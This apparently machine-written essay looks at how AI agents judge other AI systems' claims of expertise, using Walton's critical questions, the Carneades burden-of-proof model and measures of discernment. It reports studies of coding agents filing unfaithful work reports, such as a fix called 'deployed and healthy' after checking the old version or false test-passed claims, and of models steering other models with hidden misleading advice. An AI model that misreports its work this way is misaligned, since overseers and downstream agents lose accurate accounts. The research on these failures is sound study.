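# Teaching AI models to question other AI systems' claims to expertise

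## Why one AI system's word can mislead another

An appeal to expertise is an argument that someone should believe a claim because an expert source asserts it. People rely on such arguments daily, as when a patient takes a drug on a doctor's word without reading the trials. This usually works out, although doctors can be wrong and some people who call themselves doctors are not. AI systems now make the same kind of appeal to one another. A program that maintains software can ask a second program, which its instructions describe as a security specialist, whether a piece of code is safe, and then act on the reply. When should it believe the reply, and can developers train it to tell good appeals from bad ones? Argumentation theory, which studies how people argue and when their arguments hold up, bears on these questions, as does experimental work on how AI models respond to what others tell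 them.

### The systems involved

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to the text it receives. Its output depends partly on its training and partly on its context, which is everything it has been given at that moment, including the user's question, documents, tool output and messages from other models. Before the work begins, a developer or operator adds a block of text called the system prompt to that context. The system prompt sets the model's task and rules, and often identifies the other participants.

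An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools, and notes that agents work with much less human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the looser term "AI system" for one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter.

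Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes after a model has learned from text. Developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, and training adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between replies or from an automatic check, for example of a sum or a piece of code. Either way, the model gets better at what the reward measures, but anything else can get worse without anyone noticing.

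### Where one model takes another's word

Delegation is the most obvious case in which one AI system's word can mislead another. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a set-up in the coding tool Claude Code in which a lead agent hands research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. Agents that work out of sight like this tend to send back a written report instead of a full record of their steps. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful claims were common in the reports it sampled, mixed in with genuine work. One agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" after a health check came back clean, but the check had covered the version running before the fix. A work report is often the only account a later agent has of what happened.

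*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines a live multi-agent system in which agents declared that a fix had passed and other agents built on the declaration. In a mechanical re-check of ten such declarations, 40% of those about code failed. Ten is far too few to establish a rate, but it is clear enough how the damage spreads. An agent that reads that a defence is active may skip its own precautions.

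Developers also have models grade other models' answers. If an answer includes the claim that all the tests passed, the grading model can accept that claim as fact or treat it as something to check. If the claim is false, a grader that accepts it gives the faulty answer a good mark and passes the error on.

An agent can also ask another agent for advice in the middle of a task. The appeal to expertise is most explicit here, because the operator often presents the adviser as a specialist. In all these arrangements, the source is the AI system that makes a claim, and the receiver is the model that must decide whether to accept it. An expert label is wording that presents a source as a specialist without giving evidence that it is one.

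### A patch and a specialist

For example, an agent that maintains a code repository might receive a patch, a small code change meant to close a security hole. The agent must decide whether to merge the patch into the program. According to its system prompt, a second agent, a security specialist, can review changes. The first agent asks for a review, and the second replies only that "the patch is safe".

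The only support for the claim is that a specialist makes it, and the only sign that the source is a specialist is a phrase in the system prompt. The agent does not know what the source examined, which model it is, or how often it has been right before. If the agent merges a bad patch, the program may gain a new security hole, or keep the old one while everybody believes it is closed. Refusing to merge is also risky, because rejecting a good patch leaves the old hole open.

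It is easy to label an AI agent an expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on teams of AI agents typically creates differences in expertise by giving the same model different role descriptions. A "security specialist" may therefore have exactly the same knowledge as the agent it advises. The label still affects how models respond. In the main test in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), most models reversed their answers, including correct ones, more often when an objection came from a "specialized" assistant than from an anonymous one.

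### Belief, approval and obedience

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to yield to a user's wishes, is a related problem. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. The security specialist is not a user and doesn't rate answers, so if that were the whole explanation, a model would have little reason to go along with the specialist.

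In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how models respond to false claims from different sources. They used two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a statement endorsing a wrong answer, and varied who made the statement. The models changed their answers far more often when the statement came from a source that looked credible, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own opinion. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to a user's false beliefs is one case of a wider tendency to revise answers based on claims in the context, and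 to give some of those claims more weight than the evidence behind them justifies. If that is right, a model that never flattered its users could still merge a bad patch because another AI system had endorsed it.

The sender's authority determines whether an agent should follow an instruction such as "Merge the patch", but it doesn't make a claim such as "The patch is safe" true. An operator can combine the two by writing in the system prompt that the agent must merge whatever the specialist approves. An agent that merges under that rule is obeying its operator, who has chosen to trust the specialist. The case is harder when the operator leaves the judgement to the agent.

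### Two opposite errors

The receiver can make a mistake by deferring to a source that is wrong. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models released by 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a task very close to the patch case. Each model saw four proposed changes to a codebase. One repaired a vulnerability, while the other three only appeared to repair it or introduced new ones. The model could read the code but not run it. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent advice with a hidden aim, either to help or to mislead. The receiver's system prompt described this advice as a suggestion from an external adviser and did not call the adviser an expert.

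Misleading advice cut the success rate on the code task by 25.8 percentage points on average. The study's other two tasks were finding a safe download among malicious websites and picking the best deal on a marketplace that included a scam. Across all three tasks, the drop was 40.6 points. The code task had only ten problems, so its figures for any single model are rough, but the overall effect is large and the models are recent.

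More encouragingly, the same study found that the models could, on the whole, tell bad advice from good when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 before going on. Misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. When the models were not asked to rate the advice, they often acted on it even when it was bad. These averages do not show that each rating was right, but they suggest that part of the problem is that the models skip a check they are able to make.

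An agent can also make the opposite error and reject a source that is right. Helpful advice in the same experiment raised average success by 19.9 points, to 91.1%, a gain that an agent would have missed by ignoring its adviser. Pappu and colleagues found a milder form of this error in teams of four models that discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On hard benchmark questions, teams drawn from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert did not close the gap. In the transcripts, the models blended the expert's view with everyone else's, whereas human teams generally reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is. When a question has one right answer, this blending loses what the expert knew. It also limits the harm a bad member can do, and a team with a saboteur in it performed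 almost as well as one without.

Measures that protect a model from misleading advice tend to make it benefit less from helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues tested a system prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative, and a separate procedure that estimates the adviser's usefulness from the value of what it recommends. When the advice was misleading, the warning recovered 18.1 points and the procedure 36.4, but when the advice was helpful, they lowered performance by 15.6 and 17.2 points, respectively.

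In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on arguments between two models over trivia questions. After training only on examples that called for resistance, Mistral-7B, a small model, improved from 25% to 65% accuracy when the other speaker tried to talk it out of a right answer, but fell from 66% to 22% when it began with a wrong answer and the other speaker offered the right one. Training only on acceptance raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation from 61% to 86% in a separate test.

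Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar effect in four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model on four datasets to keep a right answer when a user objected without giving evidence. In three of the models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets. In nine of these twelve cases, the model also became less ready to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence, on at least one of two measures. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on a fact-checking dataset yielded to pressure 33 points less often but also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. The training did not reduce yielding at all in the fourth model, Qwen3-8B.

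Part of the reason is how models are rewarded. If every suggestion in a set of examples is wrong, a model that never changes its mind gets full marks. Much of the research has had the same problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that studies of how models behave under challenge have mostly counted the right answers they abandoned, not the wrong answers they corrected.

There is also evidence that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights inside the models. Shapira and colleagues identified the weights that most supported deference to users in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions in total, to zero. Deference to users fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even though these sources had played no part in choosing the weights. Outsiders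 can't run that experiment on models whose weights are secret, but the behaviour of newer models also suggests a link. Given a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of those from a user and 98% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5's lower figures are partly due to its passing up far more of the corrections it should have taken.

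The trade-off may be avoidable. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues got much better results by mixing both kinds of example, and Ma and colleagues found that joint training softened the conflict, though it did not remove it everywhere. But the patch-merging agent still needs a way to sort the claims it receives, because making it more suspicious or more trusting of all of them would not be enough. The three main candidates are critical questions, calibration and debate. Critical questions are a standard set from argumentation theory about where an appeal to expertise can fail, and the agent would use them to test the specialist's verdict before relying on it. Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. If the agent knew how well calibrated the specialist was, it could judge how much weight to give the claim that "the patch is safe". In debate,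 another AI system would argue that the patch is dangerous, the specialist would have to answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them would decide.

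## The argument from expert opinion and its six critical questions

Logic textbooks long treated the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Researchers who studied many real examples found that many were reasonable, which left the problem of telling the good ones from the bad. The philosopher Douglas Walton worked on common types of argument, including this one, from the 1980s until his death in 2020. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) argues that a listener does better to question an expert's claim than to accept or reject it on trust alone.

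Walton's method uses argumentation schemes, which are templates for common types of argument. Each scheme has premises, a conclusion, and its own critical questions.

### The scheme

Walton's first version, from 1989, has three premises. E stands for the expert, D for a field of knowledge and A for the claim.

- Premise: E is an expert in D.
- Premise: E asserts that A is known to be true.
- Premise: A falls within D.
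- Conclusion: A may plausibly be taken to be true.

The security specialist's verdict on the patch fits this scheme. The specialist is an expert in software security, it asserts that the patch is safe, and the safety of a patch is a matter of software security. So the agent may plausibly take the patch to be safe.

Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a shorter version in 2008, in a book that became the standard reference on schemes.

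- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject domain S, and S contains A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true (or false).
- Conclusion: A is true (or false).

This version now puts the requirement that the claim belong to the expert's field in the major premise, where it is easier to overlook. It also omits "plausibly" from the conclusion, although Walton continued to insist that the argument supports only provisional acceptance.

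Neither version includes a reason to give an expert's word any weight. A third version adds one as a premise: if E is an expert in a domain that contains A, and E asserts A, then A is true. This is false as a strict rule, because experts make mistakes. Walton reads it as defeasible, meaning it is reasonable to rely on it for now, but new information can overturn the conclusion.

### How a reasonable argument can fail

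Someone who wants to resist a deductively valid argument can deny a premise or argue that the conclusion is false, but can't accept the premises and object to the step from them to the conclusion. If the argument is defeasible, they can also object to that step. The philosopher John Pollock explained this with an example that Walton repeats. An object looks red to me, which is a reason to think it is red. Then I learn that a red light is shining on it. White things also look red under a red light, so the object's appearance is no longer much of a reason to think it is red, though it may still be.

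Pollock called the news about the light an undercutter, because it attacks the link between the premises and the conclusion. A rebutter is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a paint receipt showing that the object is white.

The same distinction applies to the patch. If the agent finds that the specialist reviewed an earlier draft, that is an undercutter. The specialist's approval is no longer a reason to merge, but the current draft may be fine. If the agent runs the original attack against the patched program and the attack works, that is a rebutter. An agent that mistakes undercutters for rebutters will reject good patches because someone reviewed them badly.

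The critical questions are a guide to where such defeaters are likely to turn up. In the 2008 version there are six, given here in slightly simplified wording:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. Opinion: what did E actually assert that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
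6. Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion?

Some of the six critical questions have subquestions. Under expertise, Walton lists whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious, though these seem just as relevant to trustworthiness.

*The Devil is in the Framework* (Makuła, 2022) shows how much can depend on the answers to the critical questions. In its example, someone argues that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe because a medical doctor says so. On one set of answers, the doctor is a paediatrician with little credibility and no evidence, whose colleagues disagree, and who said only that she wasn't sure the vaccines were safe for children. On another set, she is a credible vaccine specialist who said exactly what the arguer reports, on good evidence, and other experts agree with her. The argument is worded the same way in both cases, so a listener can't tell them apart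 until someone asks the questions.

### Who has to bring the evidence?

Under Walton's basic rule, an argument from expert opinion defaults when someone asks a critical question, and stands again once the arguer answers adequately, until the next question. If asking is enough to make the argument default, a stubborn listener can block any expert indefinitely just by asking more questions, but otherwise an expert can ignore every question and still expect belief.

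This dispute is about the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence when someone raises a critical question. Walton encountered it in 2001, when Reed asked whether an argument diagram could show the critical questions as statements. Walton couldn't see how, because some questions seemed to defeat an argument when asked, while others had no effect until the questioner backed them up.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, turned that difficulty into the solution. Carneades is a formal model of argument, also implemented as software, and takes its name from an ancient Greek sceptic. In it, the burden can differ from one question to the next. The critical questions become extra premises of the argument, and every premise is one of three types:

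- An ordinary premise needs support from the start.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer must support it.
- An exception would defeat the argument if it were true, but it counts as false until the questioner supports it.

How a premise is treated depends on its type and on how far the discussion has progressed. In the table, "support" means arguments strong enough to meet the applicable standard of proof.

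| | Stated, not yet questioned | Questioned | Finally accepted | Finally rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only with support | Holds only with support | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds only with support | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Harmless without support | Harmless without support | Defeats the argument | Harmless |

Questioning a statement moves it from the first column to the second. Only the middle row changes between the two columns, so only an assumption can fail because someone questioned it and got no answer. Pollock's red light is an example of an exception. Asking whether there might be a red light doesn't affect the argument, but finding one defeats it.

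Gordon and colleagues treat the expert's credibility and the backup evidence as assumptions, reasoning that experts are generally credible and usually have evidence for what they say. They treat unreliability and conflict with other experts as exceptions. Their general principle is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. An expert knows the basis for their opinion and can state it. But they can't easily prove that they have never been unreliable, whereas a critic needs only one example of unreliability. The catalogue entry Walton printed in 2014 keeps the evidence assumption and both exceptions but drops the assumption about credibility.

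The field and opinion questions repeat what the premises already assert, and some theorists have called such questions redundant. Gordon and colleagues disagree because it matters in a real exchange whether silence counts as consent. They treat these premises as ordinary premises, which the arguer must support even if the listener says nothing.

Gordon and colleagues call these assignments a matter of policy that depends on the domain, since logic does not determine them. This leaves open whether AI sources should face different burdens from human experts. The arguer and the questioner in this model of argument are roles, and a single agent can play both while it considers a claim.

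### The patch under questioning

Suppose the agent has only the label in the system prompt and the words "the patch is safe" when it starts to ask all six questions about the specialist's verdict.

The only support for the system's *expertise* is the operator's description. If an agent accepts that description, the argument can proceed. If the agent asks what makes the system a specialist and nobody can say, the argument fails under the 2007 version, which treats credibility as an assumption. The later version gives much the same result, because it treats being an expert as an ordinary premise and a label alone is weak support for it.

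The *field* question matters because a single decision can depend on claims from different fields. An agent deciding whether to merge the patch needs to know whether it opens a security hole and whether it breaks the payment page, but only the first is a security matter. If nothing shows that the specialist's competence covers a claim, the argument fails for that claim, even if it holds for a narrower one.

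The word "safe" is also ambiguous when the agent asks the *opinion* question. The specialist may have meant only that the patch contains no malicious code. The agent wants to know that the patch closes the old hole and opens no new one, which is a much stronger claim. Unless the specialist confirms the stronger claim, the argument lacks the premise that the specialist asserted it.

For the *trustworthiness* question, by contrast, the agent needs evidence that the specialist is unreliable to defeat the argument, such as a log showing that the specialist approved two earlier patches without opening the files. If the agent only asks whether the specialist is reliable and gets no reply, the argument still stands.

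The same goes for *consistency*. If no other reviewer has looked at the patch, there is no known disagreement, and the argument stands. It would no longer stand if a second competent reviewer disagreed.

The specialist's four-word reply is most vulnerable to the *backup evidence* question. Under the model, the agent may assume that the specialist had grounds until it asks for them. If the agent asks "What did you check?" and the specialist doesn't answer, the argument fails. An answer such as "I ran the original attack against the patched build and it failed" restores the argument, at least until the agent finds a reason to doubt the test.

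An unanswered question about expertise, field, opinion or evidence stops the agent from relying on the specialist, but an unanswered question about trustworthiness or consistency doesn't. Even when the agent can't rely on the specialist, the failure only undercuts the argument. The agent loses a reason to believe that the patch is safe without gaining a reason to believe that it is dangerous. It can ask someone else or run its own tests.

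This procedure would not catch a specialist that invents its evidence. Any evidence, good or bad, satisfies the sixth question as worded, and a fluent reply about a test that never took place would make the argument acceptable again until the agent checked.

### How much proof is enough

The three types of premise determine who bears what lawyers call the burden of production, the duty to put some evidence forward. The burden of persuasion decides who loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a murder trial. A defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence for it, such as a witness who says the victim attacked with a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence.

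In Carneades, the burden of persuasion depends on a standard of proof that can vary by claim. The 2007 paper used three simple standards, and by 2014 Walton was describing four, modelled on legal standards. An argument is applicable if its premises hold. Let P be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a claim, and C the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it.

- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
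- Preponderance of the evidence: in addition, P > C.
- Clear and convincing evidence: in addition, P > α and P − C > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: in addition, C < γ.

The user chooses the thresholds α, β and γ. The weights come from the audience the argument has to convince, which here is the agent. If the agent gives the specialist's argument a weight of 0.6 and the best argument against the patch 0.4, the claim that the patch is safe meets the preponderance standard. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the claim fails the clear and convincing standard, because the weights differ by only 0.2, which is less than β.

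Preponderance, the default standard, is risky for this agent. When nobody argues against the patch, C is in effect zero, and even a very weak argument in favour is enough to meet the standard. An operator who wants an unopposed verdict to count only if it is strong has to choose a standard with a minimum weight, such as clear and convincing evidence.

In this version of Carneades, only the strongest argument on each side matters, so five modest reasons count no more than the best of them. Walton acknowledged that the system could not yet combine arguments that support one another, and version 4 later added a way to do it.

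In *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*, Grossi and Modgil (2018) instead rank arguments by how many others attack them and how many defend them against those attacks. Their method needs no external weights, which is useful when nobody knows what the weights should be. But because it only counts arguments, it can't treat a proven lie as more serious than a vague credential.

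### When two experts disagree

Walton describes a case with two experts, Bob and Bill. Bob asserts A, Bill asserts the opposite, and each gives evidence. The audience accepts every premise on both sides. Under the preponderance standard, neither A nor its opposite is acceptable, because neither side outweighs the other.

The deadlock ends if the audience has grounds for giving one argument more weight, or if someone defeats one of the arguments. Merely saying that Bill is untrustworthy changes nothing, because untrustworthiness is an exception. If the critic shows that Bill has lied in the past, Bill's argument fails, Bob's stands unopposed, and A becomes acceptable.

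Because the two reviewers are deadlocked over the patch, the agent cannot conclude that it is safe or that it is dangerous. Whether the agent should merge the patch depends on which claim the operator wanted proved. It should wait if the rule is to merge only patches shown to be safe, and merge if the rule is to accept any patch not shown to be dangerous.

In Walton's example, Bill's opinion is a rebutter, to be weighed against Bob's. But the catalogue entry lists conflict with other experts as an exception, which works as an undercutter. If Bob's argument is much stronger, it wins when the two are weighed, but an established exception defeats it regardless of its strength. An agent that applied the exception literally could never accept a specialist's claim that another expert disputed, however poor the objection, so weighing seems the better reading.

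Walton also tests the model on a real dispute. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a Greek statue of a standing youth. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's surface. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, so the statue could not be a forgery. In the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same effect in a laboratory. Her result removed Margolis's main reason for ruling out a forgery, though it didn't show that the statue was one. The statue's paperwork was also suspect because a letter dated 1952 carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972.

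Walton thinks that before Kastner's result, the case for the statue's authenticity might have met the preponderance standard but failed a higher one. He thinks the higher standard is right because forgers are so skilled. The museum's label reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

### Is an expert's word worth anything by itself?

All of this assumes that an expert's assertion is some reason to believe it. Mizrahi (2013) denies that in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, arguing that an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it doesn't.

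Much of the evidence concerns forecasts and clinical judgement. Philip Tetlock's long-running study of predictions by academics, economists, journalists and policymakers found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Other studies found that clinical psychologists got no better results in therapy than non-experts, and that simple decision procedures often beat expert judgement. Mizrahi points out that nobody would rely on a watch that was right 55% of the time, and that experts deserve no more confidence than their accuracy warrants.

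Walton replies that Mizrahi has attacked a stripped-down version of the argument. Mizrahi's version has one premise, "Expert E says that p", and concludes p directly from it. It leaves out whether E is a real expert, whether p is in E's field, and everything else the critical questions are meant to bring out. Walton holds that moving from this one premise to the conclusion is exactly the error the questions are meant to prevent.

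The point about the single-premise form is fair, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The fuller scheme still relies on the conditional that an expert's assertion within the right field may plausibly be taken as true. Walton says this conditional is defeasible, a third kind distinct from the deductive and the statistical. Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, replies that asserting it without argument assumes what is in dispute. Defining experts as people who are usually right doesn't help either, because then no study could find experts to be unreliable. Mizrahi seems to be right about this. A default rule in favour of experts needs a justification, and it is hard to see what could justify it except that experts are right often enough. A Bayesian reading of the scheme starts from that reliability.

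The evidence that expert opinion is unreliable is weaker than Mizrahi suggests. Tetlock's experts were predicting political and economic events, which is much harder than reporting what is already known in a field. Martin Hinton, in *Mizrahi and Seidel* (2015), concludes that the studies show expert predictions to be unreliable but give no reason to distrust expert opinion in general. Mizrahi himself cites a 1 in 12 chance that a doctor's diagnosis is wrong enough to risk serious harm, which is alarming but far below the 1 in 2 chance of error in a coin toss.

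Mizrahi also argues that experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance, since novices can only guess and a guess is right half the time. This argument holds only if each question has two possible answers and the novices know nothing about the subject. But one of the studies compared senior doctors with interns, who have been through medical school.

Makuła thinks the whole dispute is verbal. Mizrahi classes any appeal that cites evidence or agreement among experts as a different type of argument. On this reading, Mizrahi has shown only that an appeal to one expert's unsupported opinion is weak, and such an appeal would also count as weak under Walton's questions.

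Makuła assumes that a claim fails the consistency question if the expert's peers have no settled view. In Carneades the claim doesn't fail, because silence from other experts doesn't count as conflict, and the expert's evidence can be assumed until someone asks for it. Mizrahi and Walton therefore disagree about the specialist's bare statement that the patch is safe. Mizrahi considers it close to worthless from the start and thinks the agent should prefer a fixed procedure, such as a set of tests. In Walton's model, the agent can act on the statement until someone asks a critical question, so the model gives little protection to an agent that doesn't ask. In code-review experiments by Robinson and colleagues, AI models often acted on bad advice that they could recognise as bad when asked to rate it.

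### Where the list comes from, and what it leaves out

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, objects to how Walton arrived at the schemes. Walton worked from the bottom up, collecting arguments that people use, sorting them by content, and turning the better ones into templates. The 2008 book has 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes. Lumer would start instead from the purpose of arguments. If that purpose is to lead people to justified beliefs, a theory should work out what an argument needs to do that and derive its standards from there. Judging Walton's schemes this way, Lumer concludes that they are neither effective nor properly justified.

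Part of the complaint is that most of the schemes omit an easily added premise that would make the argument conclusive. Walton and Reed did add one for expert opinion, the conditional premise, but Mizrahi challenges that premise, and stating it doesn't justify it. Walton later defended the schemes on practical grounds, as a means of acquiring knowledge. That defence holds only if people or machines that use the scheme and its questions end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones than those that don't. Experiments can test this, and a developer who wants a useful checklist may not mind that it lacks a deeper justification.

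Walton drew the six questions from examples of fallacious appeals to experts and from years of teaching students to handle them. The questions reflect how such appeals have gone wrong among people, and this method does not guarantee a complete list.

Walton never claimed that the list was complete. The six are the basic questions, but there are others, and the right ones may depend on the setting, since a witness in court calls for different questions from the writer of a scientific paper. In 1989 the list had no separate question about personal reliability, and one of its questions was whether the opinion agreed with the available objective evidence. By 2008 that had become a question about the expert's own evidence. The older list would prompt an agent to compare the specialist's verdict on the patch with its own test results, whereas an agent using the newer list could get satisfactory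 answers to all six questions without running any tests.

A longer list of questions could cover more problems, but there would always be another possibility. For example, somebody may have altered the specialist's message on its way to the agent, or the patch may have changed after the review. Carneades limits endless questioning by requiring evidence for exceptions, so the agent doesn't have to rule out every conceivable problem before it acts. However, this means a problem doesn't defeat the argument if nobody has evidence of it or has thought to look for it.

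## Discernment and how to measure it

To find out whether the critical questions help an agent, researchers need to measure its discernment, which is how much more readily it accepts true claims than false ones. An agent can become more reluctant to accept claims in general without becoming more discerning.

Research on how people judge news shows the difference between discernment and general doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, they rated true items 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones, a large gap. They also leaned slightly towards doubt, identifying false news better than true news. When a headline went against a reader's politics, the lean towards doubt grew by 0.78 standard deviations, but the gap between true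 and false items hardly changed, because readers were more likely to disbelieve the other side's true stories as well as its false ones.

### Vigilance is not distrust

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation by assessing both the source and the content of what they hear. They call this capacity epistemic vigilance and describe it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people are comfortable close to strangers because they watch where others are going and pay more attention to anyone who looks careless or aggressive.

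Vigilance towards the source concerns whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, that is, whether they have genuine information and intend to share it. Both can vary with the situation. Joan may be reliable on Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one. Walton's questions about expertise, field and trustworthiness are ways to check the source. Vigilance towards the content means checking a claim against what the listener already believes. If a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to become less confident in either the source or the belief. The patch-merging agent is in this position if it has found a hole in the patch and the specialist then calls the patch safe.

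### Harmful and beneficial revision

The usual experiment has a model answer a question, shows it someone else's claim, and has it answer again. A harmful revision changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to a right one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

- Harmful revision rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)
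- Beneficial revision rate = P(final answer right | first answer wrong)

The agent reviewing the patch makes a harmful revision if it correctly rejects a bad patch but later merges it, or correctly accepts a good patch but later rejects it.

Either rate alone can mislead. Qu and colleagues showed four small open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers, and in one condition then asked the models to reconsider. This extra step cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right. The models had mostly gone back to their first answers, whether or not those were correct.

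*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports the reverse failure in a chemistry model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the message as an order to change the answer rather than as evidence about whether it was right.

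The pairing of messages with answers also matters. Ma and colleagues supplied evidence only when the model's answer was wrong, so a model that changed its answer in response to anything resembling evidence would do well.

### When does changing an answer pay?

Most of a good model's first answers are right, so it has many more chances to make a harmful revision than a beneficial one. Tang and Lin turned this into an exact rule in their audit of how models revise yes/no decisions. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model revises, and b the share of wrong answers that it revises. Revision loses a × h of all the answers and gains (1 − a) × b. Accuracy therefore rises only if

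(1 − a) × b > a × h, or equivalently b/h > a/(1 − a).

If a model makes 1,000 decisions with 90% accuracy, 900 of its first answers are right and 100 are wrong. If it then revises 5% of the right answers, it loses 45. To break even, it must correct 45% of the wrong ones, which is nine times the rate at which it revises right answers. This break-even ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. At 96% accuracy, a model that revises 5% of its right answers loses 48 per 1,000 decisions and has only 40 errors to fix, so revision lowers its accuracy even if it fixes them all.

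If a question has only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. If it has more than two, the model may replace one wrong answer with another, so b must count only the revisions that end on the right answer.

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) uses a single score, the beneficial rate minus the harmful rate when someone suggests a specific answer. A model that corrects 45% of its errors and gives up 5% of its right answers scores 0.40, and if it starts at 90% accuracy, it gains as many right answers as it loses. A model that corrects 90% and gives up 50% also scores 0.40, but over 1,000 questions at the same starting accuracy, it gains 90 right answers and loses 450. *Wavering Oracles* therefore treats both rates as essential alongside the score.

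### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates discernment from readiness to concede. In this setting, it assumes that every challenge leaves the listener with some degree of conviction that the challenger is right, and that the listener concedes when this conviction passes a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case but is higher on average when the challenger is right. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and is negative when the listener concedes readily and positive when the listener is reluctant to.

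Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an everyday example of a threshold changing while discernment stays the same. Higham had taught in Canada, where essays average about 70%, and marked his first British essays the same way. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so he re-marked them, aiming for an average of about 62%. He still thought the same essays were good and the same ones poor, but he had changed how good an essay had to be for each mark.

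Estimating d′ and c takes two rates. The hit rate H is how often the listener concedes when the challenger is right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it concedes when the challenger is wrong. As *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* explains, false alarms can come from an inability to tell true from false or from a low threshold for acceptance. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

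where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for an example. When a user simply disagreed, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 conceded in 79.1% of conversations if the user was right and 55.3% if the user was wrong. Since z(0.791) is 0.81 and z(0.553) is 0.13, d′ is 0.68 and c is −0.47. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna conceded in 46.0% and 4.0%, for a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.92. Luna was much better at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones, and also much less inclined to concede. A measure that counted only accepted corrections would rank DeepSeek higher.

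The theory assumes that pushing a model towards one response moves the threshold without changing sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models and found it approximately true. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where no rate was close to its limit, while d′ did so in only 3. The threshold depended on the prompt as well as the model, so a measured bias applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

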